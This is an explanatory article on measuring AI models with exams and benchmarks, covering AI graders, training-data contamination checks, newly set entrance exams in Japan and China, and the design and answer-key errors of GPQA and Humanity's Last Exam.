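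Choosing the best of several methods can raise a score, just as choosing the best of several answers can. Choi and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on the 95 multiple-choice questions and got 51, 47 and 44 correct answers. They used the prompt that gave 51 for the reported grades, but noted that the differences could be due to chance. Nearly all of the gap came from the taxation exam, where ChatGPT ranked second from last even with the chosen prompt.

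*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates must be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience. They answer 50 questions and then write a judgment on an invented case. The team ran the models just after the human candidates had finished, without having seen the questions beforehand. They kept to the same time limits and made no corrections to the models' answers.

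On 249 questions from earlier years, GPT-4.1 did best, with 88.4%, when an elaborate search system gave it statutes, commentary and past judgments. The team therefore used that system in the exam, and GPT-4.1 scored 74%. A simpler search that they tried afterwards would have scored 84%, but they had to choose a system before the exam and so could not report the higher score. The 2025 questions may also have been harder, as the examining committee told them.

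People can also help a model through its instructions. At Minnesota, the researchers used standard prompts, but they told ChatGPT not to invent cases, listed the relevant cases where an exam required them, and had it write long essays section by section. At Reading, the researchers asked for 2,000 words to get 1,500, because GPT-4 tended to stop short. When one question there asked students to choose a well-designed object and explain why it was good, the researchers chose the object themselves, a revolving door with push plates. These steps helped the models without writing the answers for them, and the forgotten instructions at Maryland show that people's handling can also lower a mark.

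### When a model marks the essay

Marking essays is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have a second language model do it. Karp and colleagues compared this method with marking by human experts on the Polish exam. The exam's official committee marked the three written judgments, and the researchers then gave the same scripts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with the marking criteria, the correct legal analysis and an instruction to grade with the critical eye of a senior judge. A script needed 50 points out of 100 to pass.

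| Script written by | Committee: substance (of 90) | GPT-4o: substance (of 90) | Committee: language (of 10) | GPT-4o: language (of 10) | Committee: total | GPT-4o: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three scripts, and GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. They nearly agreed about the language of the two better scripts but disagreed about the law. For the choice and use of legal provisions, worth 30 points, the committee gave every script zero and GPT-4o gave every script 28. GPT-4o's best and worst marks were only five points apart, compared with 29 for the committee, even though Bielik 2.6, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, had produced something closer to an outline than a judgment.

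Karp and colleagues had planned to hide which scripts came from machines, but the official questions had to stay secret until the recruitment results came out, so the committee knew in advance that it was marking AI. Its members said this made no difference because the scripts were so unlike human ones. Graders usually believe they are unaffected by such knowledge, and a more sympathetic reader might have given GPT-4.1 a few more points for legal provisions. But many of the faults were factual. All three judgments named the wrong composition for the panel hearing the case, and the committee found citations of articles that do not exist. The exam also fails any script with a fundamental error, whatever its total points. Knowing that the scripts came from AI could therefore have lowered these marks somewhat without changing the results.

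The committee's comments suggest that fluent writing misled GPT-4o. GPT-4.1's judgment had the format and tone of a real one, and even the committee at first took the fluent scripts for sound, remarking of one that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Karp and colleagues found that GPT-4o's feedback focused on surface features and missed the legal and logical errors that the committee had listed. These failures may not be due only to GPT-4o being a language model. It was older than the model whose work ranked highest, and a newer grader, or one that looked up each cited article, might do better.

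AI graders have a better record with students' answers. The research Posner discussed used exams in four subjects from leading American law schools, and with a detailed rubric the models' grades reached a correlation of up to 0.93 with the human grader's. Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so it doesn't change if one grader adds 60 points to every mark. GPT-4o's totals have a correlation of about 0.80 with the committee's, even though GPT-4o got every pass/fail decision wrong. Three scripts are too few to estimate a correlation, but this example shows why the size of the marks needs checking too.

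Style may also mislead graders more when they mark models than when they mark students. Students who write clearly and confidently tend to know the subject, so a grader swayed by style will often rank them correctly. Leading models write this way whether or not the content is right.

Law professors disagree about using AI graders even for students. One told ABA Journal that he had seen only one outright hallucination in more than 1,000 interactions with his system. That suggests the system rarely invents facts, but it doesn't show whether its grades are right. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the blind graders at Minnesota, refuses to let AI mark first because students expect a human to grade them.

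How much an AI grader matters depends on the task. For the medical questions without answer options, the grader only had to decide whether a short answer matched the key, and a veterinarian's check supported the AI grades. The written part of the CFA Level III exam, which o4-mini graded alone, leaves more to the grader's discretion than those short answers but less than a Polish judgment does. Models' scores on that part are therefore weaker evidence than their multiple-choice scores.

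## Questions the model has seen and questions it has not

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can raise a score without making the model any better at the subject, and even a fair grader can't tell whether the model worked out an answer or had read it during training. Some of the past papers and practice books that OpenAI used to test GPT-4 may have been in the model's training data.

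### Copies, variants and ordinary study

A model may have read an exam question word for word, along with its answer. It may have read a close variant, such as a paraphrase, the same problem with different numbers, or a forum post in which candidates discuss the questions they were asked. Or it may have read only textbooks and past papers on the same subject. This last case doesn't count as contamination because students are allowed to prepare the same way, although a model can read far more than a person can.

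*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as the ability to reproduce a previously seen token sequence almost exactly. This typically works only if the wording has changed very little, so one possible test is to reword a question and see whether the model still answers correctly. The guide also warns against treating every correct recall as memorization. Some exam questions ask for the meaning of a technical term, which a person who had never seen the term couldn't work out either.

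Dates help to show whether a model could have seen an exam's questions in training. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) used medical exam papers that Poland's chamber of physicians published on 3 April 2023. Two of the models tested had training data that ended in September 2021, so they can't have seen those files. A third model had data up to December 2023. The chamber kept each answer key in a separate file that listed only question numbers and letters, so even that model would have had to match the answers to the questions. But doctors may have discussed the questions and answers online before the official release, and a search for the official wording would miss those discussions.

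The possible damage depends on how many questions the model has seen. If a share q of the questions are copies, and the model gets a fraction a of the unseen questions right and a fraction b of the copies, its score is

(1 − q)a + qb.

If a fraction q of the questions are copies, and the model gets a fraction b of the copies and a of the other questions right, the copies add q(b − a) to its score, which is at most q(1 − a). If a fifth of the questions are copies and the model gets 80% of the others right, contamination adds at most four percentage points. Copies raise a strong model's score less because it would have answered most of them correctly anyway.

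### OpenAI's matching check

In 2023 OpenAI searched GPT-4's pre-training data for the exam questions. A program deleted all spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the data. OpenAI then recalculated each exam score without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the two scores. The table gives both scores for GPT-4 with images.

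| Exam | Questions flagged | All questions | Without flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP US History | 73% | 5 | 5 |
| LSAT | 39% | 163 | 169 |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 163 | 165 |
| GRE Verbal | 25% | 169 | 169 |
| SAT Math | 7% | 710 | 700 |
| AMC 12 | 4% | 60 | 62 |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 | 298 |

The lower-score rule sometimes lowered GPT-4's reported results slightly. Its SAT Math score fell by ten points, and the version without images dropped from a 5 to a 4 on AP World History. OpenAI found that removing flagged questions changed scores only slightly, raising them about as often as lowering them, and concluded that contamination had very little effect.

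On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64% of the flagged questions right and 84% of the others. Having read a question can hardly have hurt its performance, so the flagged questions were probably harder. Because the two groups may differ in difficulty, comparing their scores can't show how much contamination helped. In the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, GPT-4 did better on the flagged questions, 76% to 60%, but only ten questions were unflagged.

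The program also flagged some questions that GPT-4 had probably not seen. It flagged all three 2022 essay prompts in each AP English exam, although most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The matches may come from quoted passages or standard instructions published much earlier, though OpenAI also says that the data included a small amount of later text.

Missed copies are more worrying. Fifty letters is about ten words, so a paraphrase that changes one word in every eight leaves no 50-letter string intact, and neither does a translation. A single changed letter in the middle of a 300-letter question, however, would rarely hide a copy, because all three strings would have to include that letter, which happens less than 1% of the time. OpenAI didn't check the data from the later training stage, which it considered too small to contain many exam questions.

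OpenAI checked benchmarks the same way, using a sample of 1,000 questions from each. It flagged about 0.6% of the MMLU sample, which by the formula above would add less than 0.1 points to GPT-4's score of 86.4%. It also found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results.

A developer can run this check because it holds the training data, but outsiders have to look for signs in a model's behaviour. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, gave models MMLU questions without the answer options, and some models supplied options identical to the originals. That is strong evidence that those models had seen the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical test worked the other way, from the options to the question.

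### Replacing the right answer

Another way to detect memorised answers is to remove the correct option from each question. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced it with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. They changed 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a Spanish university-entrance set that had never been public. The table shows accuracy before and after the change, with each test in its original language.

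| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Unpublished set, original | Unpublished set, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 84% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |

On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues read the larger loss on MMLU as a sign of contamination. But the models can't have memorised the unpublished questions, so contamination can explain only a small part of the loss. It may explain none of the difference between the two sets, because some of the unpublished questions had three options instead of four, which could also have affected the loss.

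The altered question is harder even for a candidate who has memorised nothing, and how much harder depends on the number of options. A candidate who only had to recognise the right answer on the original must reject every other option on the altered version. Someone who correctly rejects a wrong option 90% of the time (an invented figure) would reject all three on a four-option question 0.9³, or 73%, of the time, and both on a three-option question 81% of the time.

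GPT-3.5's 9% is well below the 25% that guessing would earn, so it must have been avoiding the new option, "None of the others." As Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out, that option is usually wrong on real tests. A model can learn to avoid it without having seen any particular question.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) made the same change to 100 MedQA questions, replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers." Medical questions often ask for the best of several possible treatments, so removing the best one can leave another that a doctor would defend. A clinician therefore checked that "None of the other answers" was really correct, which left 68 questions. All six models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

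The two reasoning models lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. The other four lost between 26 and 38 points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%. The letter's text and table differ on which drops belong to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Because the test had 68 questions, the true loss for DeepSeek-R1 could be from about 3 to 19 points.

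The altered questions required more medical knowledge, although the medicine itself had not changed, so even a model that truly reasoned might have done worse on them. Bedi and colleagues go too far in arguing that such a model would have done equally well on both versions. No doctors took both, so it is unknown how much a person would lose. Still, a loss of 38 points looks too large for a capable doctor, which suggests that the weaker models often picked a familiar-looking answer without ruling out the rest.

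The better results of reasoning models also call for some caution, because "None of the other answers" was correct on all 68 questions and a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) describes a test in which that option was right only a quarter of the time. Reasoning models chose it 56% of the time on average and other models 30%, apparently because reasoning models more often suspected a trick question. The paper also reports that most reasoning models rarely chose it when a correct option was present, which is hard to reconcile with the 56%, so the size of this bias is unclear. Most models in that study lost between 2 and 15 points when the right answer was missing, much less than in Bedi's study.

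### Rewording the questions

Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft Research built a benchmark, MMLU-CF, to avoid contamination. They collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 websites, removed badly formed ones, and chose 50,000 whose difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o on a ten-level scale, centred on level 6. Three language models then checked these for quality, and the final set has 20,000 questions. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on MMLU-CF.

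The 14.6-point drop may be weaker evidence that GPT-4o had memorised MMLU than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues made changes to the new questions and report scores after each one.

| Version of the MMLU-CF questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 79.8% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Reworded | 78.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| Reworded, options shuffled | 77.9% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
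| Reworded, shuffled, some options replaced | 73.4% | 58.2% | 57.1% |

GPT-4o's score fell 8.2 points before anyone altered a question. Most of that drop probably comes from the harder questions, because nearly a third of MMLU's questions were rated below difficulty level 4. Rewording and shuffling, which shouldn't affect anyone who understands the question, lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points, GPT-3.5's by 2.5 and Llama's by 2.0.

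The last 4.5 points came from replacing one option with "None of the other choices" in about half of the questions. The replaced option was correct about a quarter of the time, so "None of the other choices" was the right answer to roughly one question in eight. As in the Spanish study, this change makes a question harder whether or not the model has seen it.

About two of the 14.6 points, then, plausibly measure how much GPT-4o relied on familiar wording. The estimate covers only the new questions, which also came from public websites, and models may have memorised more of MMLU itself. Some of the 8.2 points could reflect that memorisation, but these results can't separate its effect from that of difficulty.

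Zhao and colleagues published 10,000 of their 20,000 questions and kept the rest secret. Before publication, nearly every model's scores on the two halves were within a point of each other, and GPT-4o's were the same. If later models do better on the public half than on the secret one, the difference will measure how far the public questions have leaked into training.

### Do newer models still lose points?

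Bedi and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025, and Zhao and colleagues' strongest model dates from 2024. In both studies that replaced the right answer, the newer reasoning models lost less accuracy than most of the others, so frontier models of 2026 probably lose even less on exam questions of this kind.

A familiarity effect still appears in other tests. *MemoReason* (September 2026) tested nine models on questions about supplied documents, before and after replacing the familiar names in each document with invented ones. When the correct answer changed along with the names, all nine models did significantly worse, and six of them dropped by between 4.7% and 7.2% on questions involving arithmetic. When the answer stayed the same, only three did significantly worse.

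A reader who relied entirely on the document would not have been affected. But the effect is too small to turn a score of 95% into a fail on any of the licensing exams.

### Exams set after the model was trained

The cleanest way to rule out that a model saw the questions in training is to use an exam that did not exist when it was trained. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) includes an early example. GPT-4 scored 0.338 on the 2023 entrance exam for India's leading engineering schools and 0.396 on the older questions in the set. Some of the older exams were easier, so having seen the questions in training explains at most part of this small gap.

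Japan's university entrance exams provide a longer record. The Common Test replaced the National Center Test, which the Todai Robot had prepared for. Nikkei, a Japanese financial newspaper, and LifePrompt, an AI start-up in Tokyo, ran models on the 15 main subjects in 2026. OpenAI's models averaged 66 out of 100 in 2024, 91 in 2025 and 96.9 in 2026, according to Nikkei figures relayed in Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions* (2026). Nikkei put the average human candidate's score at 58.1. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 91.4 in 2026.

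OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking got full marks in nine entrance exam subjects. The exam took place on 17 and 18 January 2026, and Bursa published the results on 22 January, so the questions can't have entered the model's training data. The models lost points on questions about world maps and in Japanese, which was GPT-5.2's weakest subject at 90%, according to Inquirer Plus' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*.

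Candidates for the University of Tokyo also sit the university's own exam, which requires written answers. LifePrompt gave the models images of the question papers, and teachers from Kawai Juku, a large chain of exam-preparation schools, marked the written answers. The table shows GPT-5.2 Thinking's totals, including the Common Test, beside the best successful applicant's. The figures come from a Kyodo News report in The Straits Times, *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities’ entrance exams with highest scores* (2026).

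| Exam | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Best successful applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, Natural Sciences III (medical track) | 503 of 550 | 453 |
| Tokyo, humanities | 452 of 550 | 434 |
| Kyoto, law | 771 | 734 |
| Kyoto, medicine | 1,176 | 1,098 |

GPT-5.2 was already on sale in January, before Tokyo held its own exam, so it can't have seen the questions in training. It beat the best human candidates, though the news reports don't say whether it could search the web.

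The teachers who marked GPT-5.2's answers compared them with the previous year's machine-written ones, so they evidently knew a model had written them. The university's own examiners marked the real applicants. A difference between markers can't easily explain the 50-point lead in the medical track, especially as GPT-5.2 got all 120 points in mathematics. The 18-point lead in the humanities, about 3% of the total, is much less secure.

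Accounts of the 2025 result differ. Kyodo reported that GPT-4 missed the minimum passing score in 2024 and that OpenAI's o1 passed for the first time in 2025. But a Yomiuri report carried by Asia News Network, *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026), quotes a LifePrompt official who said ChatGPT had not come within range of passing "last year". The official also said that reaching the top score took two years, which fits a failure in 2024 better than one in 2025. Yomiuri gives the 2025 mathematics score for science applicants as 38 out of 120, which makes a pass on the harder tracks doubtful.

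If Kyodo is right, a machine first passed the exam four years after the Todai Robot's 2021 target. Kyodo also reported that ChatGPT earned only 25% on essay-style questions "in subjects like World History", which still seemed to fit Noriko Arai's 2016 remark that AI was bad at questions that need a broad grasp of meaning.

Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026), which relays Nikkei's account, reports that the 25% was GPT-5.2's mark in Tokyo's world history exam. The graders found that it had "knowledge but weak logical connections", and it also lost points for exceeding the length limit. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the same exam and 70% in Japanese history, and beat GPT-5.2 on the humanities total. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got the highest mark in Japanese history and passed every track. Weak history essays were therefore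 a fault of one model in 2026 and no longer a general limit of language models.

### The 2026 gaokao

The gaokao, China's national university entrance exam, takes place every June. On 24 June 2026 the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News reported how eight models had done on that year's papers (*广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*, 2026). Its education research institute used the best web version of each model at the highest reasoning setting, gave them all the same prompts, and accepted only the first answer.

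Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, tied for first in the physics track with 708 out of 750. Only Spark X2 reached 700 in the history track. These scores would have put the models among the top candidates, whose exact results Guangdong province does not publish.

Two experienced teachers marked the written answers independently and blind. Because no students' work was mixed in, they could still have marked machine answers more harshly or leniently than students' answers.

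The teachers gave Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Max the highest mark for the Chinese essay, 57 out of 60, deducting one point for length and two for a weak ending. GLM-5.2 got the lowest essay mark, 53, partly because its examples were conventional and lacked individual cases. In mathematics, Spark X2 earned 15 of the 17 points on the final problem and lost the other two for using a symbol from university mathematics.

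This test does less to rule out contamination than the January exam in Japan. The institute pieced the question papers together from versions circulating online, which may differ from the real papers. It used Shandong province's geography paper because it did not have all of Guangdong's. Since copies were already online, a model with web access might have found them along with published solutions. Yangcheng Evening News did not report whether web search was switched off.

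### New questions of a familiar kind

If a model is older than an exam and has no web access, it can't have seen that exam. But a new exam can still include old questions. American bar examiners and the NRC have both reused questions.

Exam writers also follow a syllabus and a style, so a new paper resembles the ones before it. A model that has read decades of Tokyo mathematics papers with worked solutions has seen most of the problem types a new paper will contain. Satoshi Kurihara, the head of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, made a related objection to the Tokyo result, telling Kyodo that people and AI should not compete on the same field because AI excels at absorbing huge amounts of existing data.

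A model's familiarity with past questions matters more for predicting how it will handle a new kind of problem than for comparing it with applicants. That comparison is still meaningful because applicants also train on past papers, and nobody discounts a student's place at Tokyo for that reason.

Exams also vary in how predictable their questions are. Wu Kang, a mathematics educator in Guangdong, told Yangcheng Evening News that gaokao mathematics now avoids standard patterns, so drilling on large numbers of problems no longer works. If he is right, high marks in gaokao mathematics are somewhat better evidence of flexible problem-solving than high marks on a more routine exam. He also expected AI to get full marks on the ordinary gaokao mathematics paper within about a year.

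Researchers have begun to produce new questions without waiting for an annual exam. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) describe MedEvalArena, a medical benchmark they can regenerate at any time, and test six frontier models on it. Regenerating a benchmark removes the advantage of having memorised the last version, but models can still learn the template if the new questions follow the same one.

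## Tests that experts wrote to be hard for language models

A new exam stops models from repeating memorised answers, but it is no harder than last year's, so the best models soon score near the top of it too. Since 2023, researchers have asked specialists to write questions that go well beyond any exam syllabus. The two best-known tests of this kind are GPQA, whose science questions people outside the field can rarely answer even with the web, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has questions from over a hundred subjects that the leading models of 2024 got wrong.

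### GPQA and the people who tried it

For GPQA, published in 2023, Rein, Hou and colleagues recruited people who held or were pursuing a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry. One specialist wrote each four-option question. A second in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback, the writer revised it, and a third tried the new version. Three specialists from other fields then attempted it with unrestricted web access, spending more than half an hour per question on average.

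Specialists answered about 65% of the questions in their own field correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Outsiders got about 34% and GPT-4 about 39%. Correcting for guessing lowers the specialists' 65% to 53%, GPT-4's score to 19% and the outsiders' to 12%.

Most later scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists in the field got right and most outsiders got wrong. The questions were chosen this way, so 65% underestimates how specialists would score on the subset. OpenAI had its own group of PhD scientists answer the Diamond questions, and they averaged about 70%.

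| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 51% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 78% |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96% |

Epoch AI measured the Llama score, and OpenAI reported the scores for o1 and GPT-6 Astra. The other three come from There's AI For That's *AI model leaderboard*, which is a weaker source. GPT-4 already did about as well as the outsiders in 2023. It scored five points above them in the original study and one point below their 34% when Epoch AI tested it on the Diamond questions. o1 was the first model to outscore the specialists, less than a year after GPQA appeared.

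GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, missing about eight questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index of model ability on 4 September 2026, calling the test saturated.

### Selecting questions that models get wrong

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) chose questions that language models got wrong, a method called adversarial selection, whereas GPQA's designers chose questions that people outside the field could not answer. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI ran HLE. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

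Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, and could become co-authors of the paper. Each question needed a short, checkable answer that a web search would not quickly turn up.

The organisers' software then put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the question had no picture, it also went to two smaller or earlier versions of o1. A question with a written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields suggested improvements, and the organisers and trained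 experts chose the final questions.

The public set of Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep another set private. About 76% of the public questions need an exact written answer, and the rest are multiple choice with five or more options. About 14% include an image. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew.

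Adversarial selection makes the first scores low even if the models are fairly capable. Suppose a model reliably answers 400 of 1,000 submitted questions, gets another 300 right half of the time, and never gets the last 300 right. Its accuracy is 55%. If the organisers discard every question it answers correctly on one try, about 150 of the questions it sometimes gets right remain, along with all 300 that it never gets right. On a second try, it answers about 75 of these 450 correctly, or 17%.

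A different model with the same overall accuracy but entirely unrelated strengths would score 55% on those 450 questions. Real models have similar training data and tend to fail on similar questions, so a new model of equal ability would score between 17% and 55%. Its higher score would look like progress, but would only reflect that it was not one of the models used to select the questions.

At HLE's launch, the four main models used to filter its questions scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero. A person who guessed on every multiple-choice question and left the others blank would get up to about 5%, more than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro scored.

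xAI's Grok 2 was not in the filter, yet it scored only 3.0%. The questions were therefore hard for that generation of models in general, and the filter's effect on the four models that it used cannot explain all of the low scores. Measuring how much of the later rise is a return from an artificially low start would require running the newer models on the rejected submissions as well. GPQA has less of this problem because its designers did not select against models, and GPT-4 started 14 points above chance.

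The models tested at launch were also overconfident. Phan and colleagues had them state a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer, and measured the typical gap between that confidence and their accuracy. For o1 the gap was 83 points. It was right only 8% of the time, so it must usually have stated a confidence of around 90%.

### HLE scores with and without tools

Some developers let a model search the web or run code while it answers HLE questions and others do not, so scores from the two set-ups belong in separate columns.

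| Model | Date | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | January 2025 | 2.7% | |
| o1 | January 2025 | 8.0% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 38.3% | |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | | 52.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 55.5% (text only) | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 61.4% (text only) | |

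The Gemini 3 Pro score comes from the Center for AI Safety, as reported by 전 (2026) in the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제*. On the same test, GPT-5.2 scored 29.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 25.8%. The 48.4% for Gemini 3 Deep Think comes from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The scores with tools are developers' figures collected in Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*.

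Artificial Analysis tests models on only the 2,158 questions without images, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those on the full set. But the best score without tools rose from 8% to about 61% in 20 months, which is far too much for that difference to explain. Phan and colleagues thought a score of 50% was plausible by the end of 2025, and models passed it some months after that.

Tools added only five points to Gemini 3 Deep Think's score, which fits how the organisers checked the questions. When a model got a question right only with a search tool, a person reviewed it and removed it if the answer was easy to find online. Some of the five points could also come from contamination, because the questions and answers are now public and a model might find them when searching the web.

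Other tests are already replacing the original HLE. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced it with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions divided equally between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* requires written answers without tools, so models cannot guess among options or search the web. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its charts covered nine benchmarks, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPQA and HLE were not among them, though one of the nine was the Artificial Analysis index, which gives HLE-Diamond a tenth of its weight.

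### Wrong answer keys and the ceiling

Adversarial selection also favors questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 3% (an invented figure) of HLE's 70,000 attempts had a wrong key. Almost all of those 2,100 questions would get through the filter, because a model would have to make the writer's mistake to match the key. They would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed.

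Reviewers could have caught such errors, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check, so many wrong answers remained in the answer key. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using a literature-search agent and independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while about 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the selection rule. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

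Phan and colleagues then ran their own audit, in which experts reviewed questions and the question writers could reply. The experts still disagreed with 15.4% of the public set, and with about 18% of the questions in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as faulty. That is close to FutureHouse's result, so the method of review explains much of the difference between the two audits. However, a specialist who finds contrary published evidence has a stronger case than one who merely disagrees, which favours FutureHouse's audit.

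Physics has a similar error rate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a 2026 study of how models reason, closely examined 99 HLE physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one, on metal fatigue, depends on the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard.

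Alibaba researchers Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest revision, *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the written solution, which isn't scored. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If all of the gain came from those questions, they make up about a quarter of the set. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find faults, which could have biased the corrections towards answers that models tend to give, though human experts made the final decisions.

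As with MMLU, faulty questions limit the score that even a perfectly informed candidate can expect. A written answer will almost never match a wrong answer key by luck, so this limit is roughly the share of sound questions. The table shows the limit for each audit, counting every disputed answer as wrong.

| Audit | Questions | Share faulty | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | about 30% | 70% |
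| Phan and colleagues | sample of the public set | 15.4% | 85% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16% | 84% |
| Zhai and colleagues | whole benchmark | about 25% | 75% |

Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4% is nearly three quarters of the available marks if the ceiling is 85%, and over four fifths if it is 75%. These ceilings are rough, since some disputed answers are surely right. A model that scored well above 85% on the original questions would have to match many of the wrong answers in the key, most likely because of contamination, meaning it had already seen them.

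### Which people should the models be compared with?

The top of the human range on a bar exam is a score that one person earned on the whole exam. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has no comparable score, because no one knows advanced mathematics, bird anatomy, chess and Biblical Hebrew to a research standard. Phan and colleagues give no human score. Live Science reports that experts score around 90% in their own fields, but that is hard to reconcile with experts disputing the answer key on 15.4% of questions.

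A single expert would do badly. Let f be the share of HLE questions within the expert's field, and suppose (an invented value) that the expert gets 85% of those right. On the rest, guessing at the multiple-choice questions earns about 5%. The expected score is then

0.85f + 0.05(1 − f).

Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, wrote 73 of the 2,500 questions (3%), the second-highest number, according to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026). An expert whose field covered 3% of the questions would score about 7%, and one whose field covered 10% would score 13%. By this estimate, o1 matched a typical specialist at launch, when its score was barely above guessing.

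Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE. No living mathematician has mastered every branch of it, but someone who had would score about 38%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro in January 2026. To match Claude Opus 5.5, a person would need expertise covering about 70% of the questions. If the human range means what one person can score, models passed it in 2025 or very early in 2026. This shows that models have broader knowledge than people, but it doesn't show that they know more than a specialist in any particular subject.

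GPQA has measured scores for the same comparison. If its three sciences had equal numbers of questions, a single scientist who scored 65% in their own field and 34% in the other two would average about 44%. Llama 3.1 405B beat that average in July 2024, two months before o1 beat the specialists.

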